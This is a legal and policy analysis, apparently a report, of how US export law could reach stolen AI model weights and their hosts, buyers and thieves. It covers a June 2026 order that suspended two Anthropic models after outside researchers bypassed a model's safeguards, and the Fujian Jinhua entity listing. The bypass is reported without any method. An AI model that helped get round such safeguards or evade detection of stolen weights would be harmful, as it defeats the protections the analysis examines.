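The prohibition depends on a separate export violation, so it does not cover a stolen EAR99 file whose first export needed no licence, but it can start to apply later. For example, the gang in Romania might sell the file to a broker, who passes it to a Russian military user. The broker needs a licence for that transfer if he knows who the user is. If he transfers the file without the required licence, a cloud company that then knowingly stores it for the user is dealing with an item connected to a violation. A bank that knowingly finances the sale could be in breach even before the transfer, because the prohibition also covers violations that are about to occur.

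The rule is harder to apply to digital copies. If the broker sells one copy lawfully to a company in Brazil and another unlawfully to North Korea, it is unclear whether a violation has occurred "in connection with" the Brazilian copy. The rule seems to have been written for things like machine tools, where each object has its own history. A narrow reading would cover only the North Korean copy and any copies made from it. BIS could argue for a broader reading, but a foreign buyer would have reasonable grounds to dispute it.

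A new control imposed after the theft would not fully solve the problem either. BIS could require a licence for later reexports and transfers of the weights, and breaches of that requirement would trigger General Prohibition 10. But the first export would have been lawful when it happened, and a holder who kept the file and ran it for the same purpose would not have made a new export or transfer.

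The Ascend example is therefore an imperfect guide to stolen weights. BIS could presume a violation for a whole class of chips because producing them normally involved steps that needed a licence. It cannot presume the same of EAR99 weights, because most of the ways they could be transferred need no licence. Investigators would have to establish where the stolen file went, who received it and what the people involved knew, and this could take far longer than copying the file.

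### The foreign buyer

Living abroad does not exempt a foreign buyer from the EAR. But if the weights are EAR99 and neither the buyer nor the intended use is prohibited, the seller usually needs no licence to reexport or transfer them, and the buyer can use them without breaking the EAR even if he knows they are stolen.

A company that pays the thief to return its weights, knowing that the thief has already exported them unlawfully, is also buying an item connected to a violation. The company would be wise to ask BIS for permission first. Sending the file back to the United States causes less trouble, because the EAR do not control imports and BIS confirmed in 2016 that such a return is not a reexport.

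A buyer might also change the model. Under a note in the 2016 rule, modifying the design of an item creates a new item, and the technology for the modified design counts as technology for the new item. BIS gave the example of a civil aircraft switch that a company adapts for a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its old classification, while the extra technology needed for the military version gets a stricter classification.

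This works well for switches, where engineers can often separate the old drawings from the new. Fine-tuning, however, can change numbers throughout a weights file, so there may be no clear way to separate the stolen part from what the buyer added. The deleted rule dealt with this by stating that fine-tuned and compressed versions stayed controlled.

Without that provision, the buyer could claim to have made a foreign model. The EAR cover many foreign-made items only if they contain more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25 per cent. Content counts as controlled only if it would need a licence for the destination, and EAR99 weights usually would not. BIS could reply that fine-tuning had not turned the stolen file into a foreign-made item. How much more training would make it one is unsettled.

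### The cloud or hosting firm

BIS can influence an American hosting company more easily than anyone else who might hold the file. The company has known premises, staff and assets in the United States, and it can cut off a customer within minutes. Whether export law requires it to do so depends on what the customer is doing.

BIS has long distinguished between giving someone a file and letting them use it remotely. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that making software available for download outside the United States counts as an export. BIS has historically not treated letting a foreign customer run software on an American server as an export, provided the customer cannot download the software and does not receive its code or other controlled technology. The November 2026 rule restricts sales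 of remote computing, but it does so through controls on chips.

A foreign customer could therefore upload stolen weights to a server in Virginia and run them from Singapore without a new export of the file. If the host lets people abroad download the file, those downloads are exports, but most exports of EAR99 weights need no licence. The EAR do not generally regulate services, but in 2016 BIS named two exceptions: General Prohibition 10 and the limits on US persons' activities in section 744.6.

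Section 744.6 may be the more useful of the two against an American host. It restricts the support that US persons give to certain weapons programmes, and BIS has since extended it to support for foreign military intelligence. Support includes any service that the person knows may assist or benefit the prohibited use. A host that knowingly runs a model for the GRU could therefore need a licence for that service, even if the weights had reached it without any earlier export violation.

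General Prohibition 10 applies if the host learns that a past violation involved the file. The host may not knowingly store or service the file after that without permission. Deleting it may also be prohibited, because the list of forbidden activities includes "dispose of". BIS would be unlikely to punish a company for removing a dangerous model, but a cautious lawyer would tell the host to block access, preserve the evidence and call BIS before deleting anything.

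If the host knows only that a rival stole the weights for commercial reasons, export law may not require it to act. The EAR impose no general duty on hosts to search customers' files for stolen models. The developer would have to rely on the host's terms of service, a court order or the host's wish not to be involved.

### Penalties and people outside US reach

ECRA sets the penalties in section 4819 of the U.S. Code. For a wilful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and, on an individual, up to 20 years in prison. It can also order the forfeiture of the exported item and the proceeds. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness. The maximum for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 figure to about $374,000 by 2025.

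If BIS valued a model's weights at $300 million, that second figure would set the maximum at $600 million. But a theft has no sale price, and the cost of training a model may differ greatly from what a thief could sell it for. A foreign company with American customers might settle a case to protect its business, but an intelligence service or an anonymous criminal would probably never pay. A prison sentence would have little effect unless the offender travels to a country that will arrest and extradite him.

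BIS can also deny a person export privileges. A standard denial order bars the person from taking part in transactions involving US items subject to the EAR, including by buying, selling, storing or using them. It also restricts others from supplying the person with such items. If the person holds stolen American weights, the order comes closer than any fine to banning their use of the copy.

BIS can issue a renewable temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the person it names, but it must show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. That is easier to show if the thief is about to send the weights to North Korea than if he is about to sell EAR99 technology to an ordinary company in Brazil. A thief with his own machines can keep running the model after BIS issues an order, although his suppliers and customers may decide that dealing with him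 is no longer worth the risk.

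## The June 2026 letter that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline in a single day by sending the company a letter. Nobody had stolen the weights of either model. Officials were worried about what foreign users could do with the models through Anthropic's own service. The case is still relevant to stolen weights because it is the best evidence of how fast the department can act and what it needs to act that fast.

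### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company had held back an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking ability. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

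The government had no formal power to approve or refuse a release. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show officials their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane, a law firm, later represented an Anthropic customer against the government.

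Within days of the release, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) includes two differing accounts of Friday 12 June. An official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the problem only as a national security threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when asked.

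The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times). It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The EAR broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation from outside the United States. The requirement therefore covered a customer in Toronto, a student on a visa in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

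The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic said that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would comply but thought the order was a misunderstanding.

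### Eighteen days offline

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the two sides talked almost every day after that. The letter was private. The public learned which laws it cited when Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies and reported its contents early that week.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. It also asked who would decide when the public could use the models again, and by what criteria.

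President Trump spoke more mildly than his officials. In an interview released on 19 June, he said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" after receiving the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction to stop officials from enforcing it, The Next Web (2026) reported.

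The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made significant progress and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first because the government could approve each organisation that used it, which was impossible for Fable 5 because it was open to the public.

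Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. His letter listed three commitments by the company: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

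Anthropic had trained an additional filter to block the technique that Amazon reported. The company says the filter works in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

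Legion then dropped its lawsuit because it had regained access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The judge never ruled on that, so the legal questions the letter raised are still open.

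### How an "is informed" letter works

An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on one company, whereas most licence requirements apply to everyone who exports a certain item or deals with a certain recipient. BIS notifies the company that it needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect when the company receives the notice. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule, collect comments or add anything to the Commerce Control List. Because the company has the letter, it can't claim it didn't know about the requirement if it goes ahead without a licence.

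BIS had used such letters fairly often before 2026, mainly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the usual pattern. BIS informs an American exporter by letter that it needs a licence to deal with particular companies that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and a broader public restriction often follows. The June letter to Anthropic was new in its breadth, covering every foreign person in the world rather than specific named counterparties.

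When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy Departments review the application along with Commerce. Under Secretary Kessler of BIS told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through this interagency review. He said that "is informed" letters do not require the other departments to sign off (S&P Global, 2026).

A committee member also asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI. He did not say in his testimony what CAISI had found before the letter went out. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through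 private letters to individual companies.

### The two powers in the letter

Lutnick's letter cited one provision of the export regulations, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, and one of the statute behind them. Section 744.22(b) is part of the controls on foreign military intelligence. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR, even an EAR99 item, when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter said there was such a risk but, as Harvard Law Review notes, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

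The Commerce Department acted under section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The two powers have different weaknesses. Section 744.22 is an established rule with a clear test, but it applies to a short list of countries, and the letter covered every country. Mayer Brown thinks the finding of risk had some factual basis, given what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The government could reply that blocking users in Russia or China does little when a military unit can open an account from a third country under a false name. That argument supports checking customers' identities, but it less clearly justifies barring a Canadian law office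 that Anthropic can identify.

Section 4817 applies to a kind of technology and is not limited to those countries, so it avoids the problem of geography, but it raises a procedural one. The four House members asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B), as they read it, requires before the government identifies a technology as emerging. If the department must finish that process before imposing even an interim control, a letter sent within a day of a warning cannot satisfy the statute. The department could answer that Congress provided for interim controls because some threats require a faster response.

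Kessler's testimony does not settle the point. He compared the letter with an ordinary licence application and said that letters need no sign-off from other departments, but the House members were asking about a separate requirement attached to one of the powers the letter invoked.

### Whether using a model online is an export

The larger dispute is over what Anthropic allegedly exported. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, their question goes to a data centre, the model computes an answer there, and the answer is sent back. The user never receives the weights, architecture or source code. The letter treated this exchange as an export of the model. For a user in Boston on a student visa, the theory was that the exchange released the model's technology to a foreign person, which would make it a deemed export.

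This theory contradicted advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that merely using software on a remote server is not an export. Companies relied on those opinions, and they were still on the BIS website when the letter went out, according to Mayer Brown. In 2016 BIS added that potential access is not a release and that a brief look at an item is not necessarily one either.

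The House seemed to share this view. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

The department has not published a defence of its reading, but legal writers have suggested two.

One argument the department could make is that access eventually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic had warned that Chinese laboratories were doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review explains that the comparison with object code weakens the argument. With much effort, an engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the EAR do not treat handing over object code as a deemed export. Distillation is also laborious, and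 even if a campaign of millions of questions amounted to a release, one customer's question would not necessarily be one.

The other defence treats the model's answers as the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it helps a foreign user build equipment or software for cyberattacks. The user clearly receives the answer, so this argument avoids the problem of what counts as a release.

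But the letter named the two models rather than a category of answers, and it did not specify which controlled items the answers would help develop. Almost all chatbot questions are unrelated to such items. To ban all foreign use on this ground, the department would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein therefore calls the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

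Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was publicly available and so fell outside the EAR, which excludes published software. That argument would have been difficult to make because, although anyone could use Fable 5, only Anthropic and its cloud partners could download it or pass it on. Legion objected that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the President's emergency economic powers. But ECRA, the statute the letter cited, contains no such protection.

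Some Treasury sanctions already cover cloud services, under the emergency powers law, which extends to many kinds of dealings besides exports. But the Treasury has no equivalent of Commerce's "is informed" letter, which was built for exports and worked the same day. The Treasury therefore had no equally quick way to use its wider powers over services on one company.

### The administration's reasons

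The fullest public account of the administration's reasons came from David Sacks, an adviser to the President on science and technology. In a post on 13 June, he wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and said the flaw was not serious. Sacks described the result of the bypass as a working cyber weapon. He called the export control a reluctant step and said he hoped Fable 5 would return soon.

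A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings first and that officials felt they had proof. According to the same account, Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

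An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If Fable 5 could find flaws in government systems faster than officials could repair them, even a short delay was valuable, whether or not other models would catch up later. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that officials feared a Chinese organisation had already gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how.

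This fear makes the finding about military intelligence easier to understand. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. An official who knew that and had just heard that the safeguards on a much stronger model could fail had reason to worry, whether or not this particular bypass was serious.

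In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the State Department and the White House, said he thought the administration was right that very capable models need regulation. He acknowledged how hard it is to write rules for technology that changes so fast, but questioned whether this flaw needed a fix within half a day or could have waited for more discussion.

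### The critics' reasons

Anthropic disputed the facts, saying on 12 June that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass and that the software flaws in question were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not given anyone abilities unique to Mythos. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

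These tests came from the company with the most to gain from them, but CAISI's later opinion supports them to some extent. CAISI thought both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government, which had shut the model down because it considered the original safeguards weak. It does not prove the order wrong, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap and officials had to decide before anyone had finished testing.

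Critics also asked why the order singled out one company. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout. In a British government test that simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model had succeeded more often. If a determined attacker could switch to GPT-5.5, the order took a tool away from defenders without hindering attackers much. How much it hindered them depends on how much weaker GPT-5.5 was than the models taken offline, and the British results suggest that it was weaker.

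The choice of target looked worse because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it in response. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but outsiders can't rule it out because the letter was private and gave no detailed reasons.

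Some of the criticism concerned the use of export controls and would apply even if the danger was real. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating the risks of advanced models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, so officials fall back on blunt ones. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. William Reinsch, a former Commerce under secretary for export administration, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own technology. He sees equal danger in controls that are too loose and does not claim to know the right balance.

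### Why the letter worked, and why it would not have stopped a thief

Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours, while saying that the order was wrong. It could act quickly because it still controlled both models and could suspend the service through which every foreign customer reached them. It also had reason to comply, since its headquarters, executives and most valuable property were within reach of American courts and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Commerce Department did not have to trace a file, identify an anonymous person or ask another government for help.

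If an intruder had instead copied the weights of Fable 5 to his own machines abroad on 11 June, the letter of 12 June would have had no effect on that copy. Anthropic's customers, including the defenders who used the model to find and fix software flaws, would have lost access, while the thief kept a version whose safeguards he could remove. The response would also have been too slow, since Anthropic needed more than four and a half hours to comply, about ten times as long as it takes to send the two-terabyte file over a fast connection.

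A letter to the developer could even do harm. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Lutnick did not exempt them for Mythos 5 until two weeks later. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem. After a theft, those researchers might also know how the intruder got in. A letter to the victim would be more useful if it exempted the company's staff and imposed a narrower restriction, such as barring the company from moving more copies to foreign data centres until investigators understood the breach.

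### Letters that could help after a theft

In the week of the June order, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who sits on a committee that oversees export controls, asked the administration to consider how to protect model weights from China and other adversaries, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). The June precedent suggests that one option after a theft is to write to the companies the thief depends on.

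An American hosting or cloud company would be the best recipient of such a letter. If investigators found the stolen file on its servers, BIS could write the same day to say that the company needs a licence before it sends the file abroad or lets any foreign person download it. This letter would have a stronger legal basis than the Anthropic one, because a download transfers the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export controls. BIS would not need to claim that using a model online is an export.

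The letter would also partly close the gap left by the withdrawal of 4E091. Most exports of EAR99 weights need no licence, but this host's exports would. If the host let a foreign customer take the file without one, it would commit a violation, and General Prohibition 10 would then apply to others who knowingly dealt with that copy. The letter would not make earlier exports unlawful.

BIS's letter should cover altered versions of the file as well as exact copies. Hosts can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing a single number in the file changes the hash. An automatic search for the original hash would miss a model that a thief had fine-tuned slightly or stored at lower precision. Hosts would need the developer's help to recognise these altered versions.

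Stopping a foreign customer from running the model on a server in Virginia is legally harder. BIS would have to argue again, as it did in June, that remote use is an export or, if the customer works for foreign military intelligence, rely on section 744.6. In practice, the cloud company might drop the customer before the legal question is settled, because it has little reason to keep a customer once the government tells it that the customer is running stolen weights.

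The other useful recipients are sellers of advanced chips, which BIS has experience regulating. If BIS suspected a particular foreign company of holding the weights, it could tell chip makers and server suppliers that they need a licence to sell to that company and its affiliates. The company would need far more chips to serve many customers than to run a single copy of the model. The letters would not affect chips the company already owned, or chips it rented from someone who had not received a letter.

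Each of these letters must also meet the requirements of the legal power it relies on. Section 744.22(b) requires an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in one of the listed countries. BIS could show this fairly easily if a Russian or Chinese military unit carried out the theft. If a criminal gang did, BIS would have to argue that the gang might sell the file to such a unit, or rely instead on section 4817, whose procedure is unsettled. A letter's worldwide reach would be easier to defend than it was in June, because a thief can resell the file through any country and each buyer can sell further copies.

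Kessler's account suggests that other departments would not slow BIS down. Finding out whom to write to would cause the delay. In June, another company reported the problem to officials, and the recipient was obvious. After a theft, the developer might take weeks to notice, and longer to tell BIS. Investigators would then have to trace the file through rented servers and false accounts. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so if the thief moved the weights to another host, BIS would have to send a new letter. Because the letters are private, other hosts would not know what to look for unless BIS or the developer told them.

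### Letters that would achieve little

If BIS knew who the thief was, it could send him a letter. The letter might have legal force even abroad, and if he later sold the weights, it would at least prove that he knew about the licence requirement. But it would not stop him from keeping and running the weights, since that involves no new export. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the letter and might learn from it that the United States had discovered the theft.

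A foreign hosting company that buys American chips or has American customers may obey the letter to protect that business. One that serves its domestic market and runs on hardware it already has can ignore the letter, and its own government may tell it to.

This tool does not work against a leak, because BIS cannot write to everyone who has downloaded the file. A letter to the developer would only remove the official version, and people could still get the leaked one elsewhere. BIS could write to the American sites that host the download, but the EAR may not cover a published file. In Schneider's interview, McGuire said that controls on models in general require the companies concerned to be within US jurisdiction and willing to cooperate.

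## Entity listing after a theft: Fujian Jinhua and Micron's memory chips

An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS knows who holds a stolen copy, it can instead add the holder to the Entity List, and suppliers everywhere then need a licence to send it items subject to the EAR. The closest precedent is the October 2018 listing of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, amid allegations that it had obtained designs stolen from the American company Micron. The listing badly damaged Jinhua, but it came two and a half years after the theft, and the damage depended on Jinhua's need for American machines.

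### How a party gets onto the list

Section 744.11(b) of the EAR allows BIS to list a party if BIS has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard requires far less evidence than a criminal conviction.

Under the rule BIS published in the Federal Register (2008), it can add a company to the Entity List for conduct that does not involve items subject to the EAR. BIS could therefore list a company for stealing EAR99 weights even if the theft did not violate the EAR, provided the theft threatened national security.

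The End-User Review Committee decides which parties to add to the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an online copy of the regulation, sets out the committee's procedures. Any member agency can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A majority can add a party, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency boards and finally to the President.

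The members have at most 30 days to vote on a proposal and could do so the day they receive it. After a final decision, BIS can publish the new entry without further interagency review. ECRA also exempts the entry from the usual public notice and comment, so a company may learn of its own listing when everyone else does. The company can ask the committee in writing to be removed, but it cannot appeal a refusal through BIS's ordinary procedure.

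BIS normally needs a name to make an entity listing. Under BIS's current section 744.16, it can also list an address that presents a high risk of diversion, for instance when it does not know who operates there. That might help if investigators traced stolen weights to a particular building, but it would be little use if they had only an online alias and a rented server.

### What a listing forbids

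Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. The licence requirement applies when the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary that receives the goods, the final recipient or the end user.

The duty to comply therefore falls mainly on suppliers, including foreign ones. The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte* (2026) describes a case against a German company that transferred items within China to a subsidiary of SMIC, a Chinese chip maker. BIS had listed the subsidiary in December 2020, and the transfers took place between March 2021 and March 2022. The settlement order came in January 2026, almost four years after the last transfer.

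A listing does not forbid the listed party to keep and use the machines and files it already has. The licence requirement also does not apply merely because the listed party is the seller, so a listed thief could still sell EAR99 weights to an ordinary company unless another control covered the sale.

A listing has more legal effect on stolen weights if it comes before the theft. Suppose a Chinese AI developer is already on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR, as Zhipu is, and copies an American model's weights. The copying is an export to a listed party, which needs a licence even for an EAR99 file. General Prohibition 10 could apply to cloud companies and buyers who knowingly deal with that copy. If BIS lists the developer only after the theft, the listing does not make the first export unlawful, and the new licence requirement covers only later shipments and transfers to the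 developer.

### The theft from Micron

Micron makes dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Around January 2016, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chip manufacturer with no advanced DRAM technology, agreed to develop DRAM technology for Jinhua. Jinhua was a new company with $5.65 billion from the Chinese government and other state bodies. Jinhua would provide $300 million for equipment, pay UMC $400 million as the work progressed, and mass-produce the chips.

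UMC put Chen Zhengkun, a former president of Micron's Taiwan subsidiary, in charge of the project, and he recruited several former colleagues, including Wang Yungming. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018), alleges that Wang downloaded more than 900 confidential files in the weeks before he left Micron on 26 April 2016. He told Micron he was leaving to work for his family's business. The files included a 233-page description of how to make one generation of chips from beginning to end, and similar documents for two later generations. Prosecutors valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion.

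UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. According to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*, UMC admitted that Wang had used one of Micron's files to adjust the design rules for the new memory. It also admitted that after its IT department found Micron material on an employee's computer, Chen approved two laptops outside the company network so staff could keep using such material undetected.

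The delays in the table start from Wang's last day at Micron. Prosecutors allege that another engineer took files in 2015, so the true delays were probably longer.

| Date | Event | Days since 26 April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2017 | Taiwanese prosecutors charge UMC and three individuals | 492 |
| 5 December 2017 | Micron sues in the United States | 588 |
| 27 September 2018 | A US grand jury indicts UMC, Jinhua and three individuals, in secret | 884 |
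| 30 October 2018 | Jinhua's listing takes effect | 917 |
| 1 November 2018 | The Justice Department unseals the indictment | 919 |
| 27 February 2024 | A judge acquits Jinhua | 2,863 |

A note by Conventus Law (2017) describes the Taiwanese charges, and *Micron Tech Says Rivals Conspired To Steal Talent, Secrets* (Greene, 2017) gives the date of Micron's suit. Commerce listed Fujian Jinhua 329 days after the suit and 33 days after the sealed indictment.

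Part of the delay was the time it took to discover the theft. But the Taiwanese charges came 425 days before the listing, so the US government could have known of the allegations for at least that long. A Commerce official signed the listing on 25 October, and it took effect five days later.

### Commerce's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence to send Jinhua any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and set a presumption that BIS would refuse applications. It allowed no licence exceptions, although shipments already on their way to Jinhua could continue.

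BIS's stated legal ground was that Jinhua posed a significant risk of becoming involved in activities that could harm US national security, not that it had been involved in theft. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) explained that Jinhua was close to completing a large amount of new DRAM capacity, probably with US-origin technology, and that this threatened the long-term survival of the American companies that supplied memory for military systems. *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (Lawder, 2018) reported that officials feared a flood of cheap chips.

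After a theft of weights, BIS could make a similar argument about a company that used the stolen model to undercut American developers. It would not have to prove who took the file. But it would have to do more to show a link to national security, because in the Jinhua case Commerce could point to specific components that the American military bought from the threatened suppliers.

### Why the listing hurt

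In October 2018 Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full production. The listing stopped Jinhua from buying American chip-making equipment, and American and European suppliers and engineers left its home city of Jinjiang, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a republished Bloomberg report. Jinhua later said the listing had wrecked its production plans and threatened its existence.

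Micron's files alone were not enough to make chips. A memory factory needs machines from a small number of suppliers, and those machines need installation, adjustment, spare parts and repairs for as long as the factory runs. Jinhua had the building and, if the prosecutors were right, the files, but it still depended on companies that had to obey American export law or had strong commercial reasons to do so. BIS cut Jinhua off from those companies before the plant was fully equipped.

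The listing may not have ended Jinhua's activity for good. In August 2023, the main association of global chip companies warned that Huawei was building a network of secret chip plants across China and said Jinhua was part of it.

### The acquittal and the current status of the listing

The criminal case ended in a trial without a jury, in which Judge Maxine Chesney found that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in US Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) called the result a setback for the Justice Department's campaign against Chinese theft of intellectual property. The three individual defendants never appeared in court. Micron and Jinhua had already settled their own dispute in December 2023.

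The acquittal did not remove Jinhua from the Entity List. Removal requires a unanimous vote of the committee or a decision by one of the bodies above it, and BIS would then have to publish the change. BIS does not appear to have done so, and the listing seems to still be in force.

The two decisions should arguably be kept separate. A court that can fine or imprison a defendant should demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas BIS was deciding whether American companies should keep equipping a factory. But the listing probably harmed Jinhua more than a fine would have, and the company got no hearing first. Commerce's argument also relied partly on the belief that Jinhua's technology was American, so the verdict weakens that argument, though it does not contradict the fear of cheap competition.

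### What a holder of stolen weights needs

Weights are much closer to a finished product than Micron's files were. A large technology company or intelligence service probably already owns the ten or so chips needed to run the two-terabyte model. A listing would not affect those chips, and the file does not need spare parts or repairs as a factory's machines do.

A holder that wants to serve millions of customers or train the model further is more exposed to a listing. It would need many more chips, as well as networking equipment, replacement parts, and electricity, and some of these come from companies that would have to comply with the listing. The holder also cannot get the developer's next model without another theft, so its advantage will shrink unless it has enough computing power to improve the copy itself.

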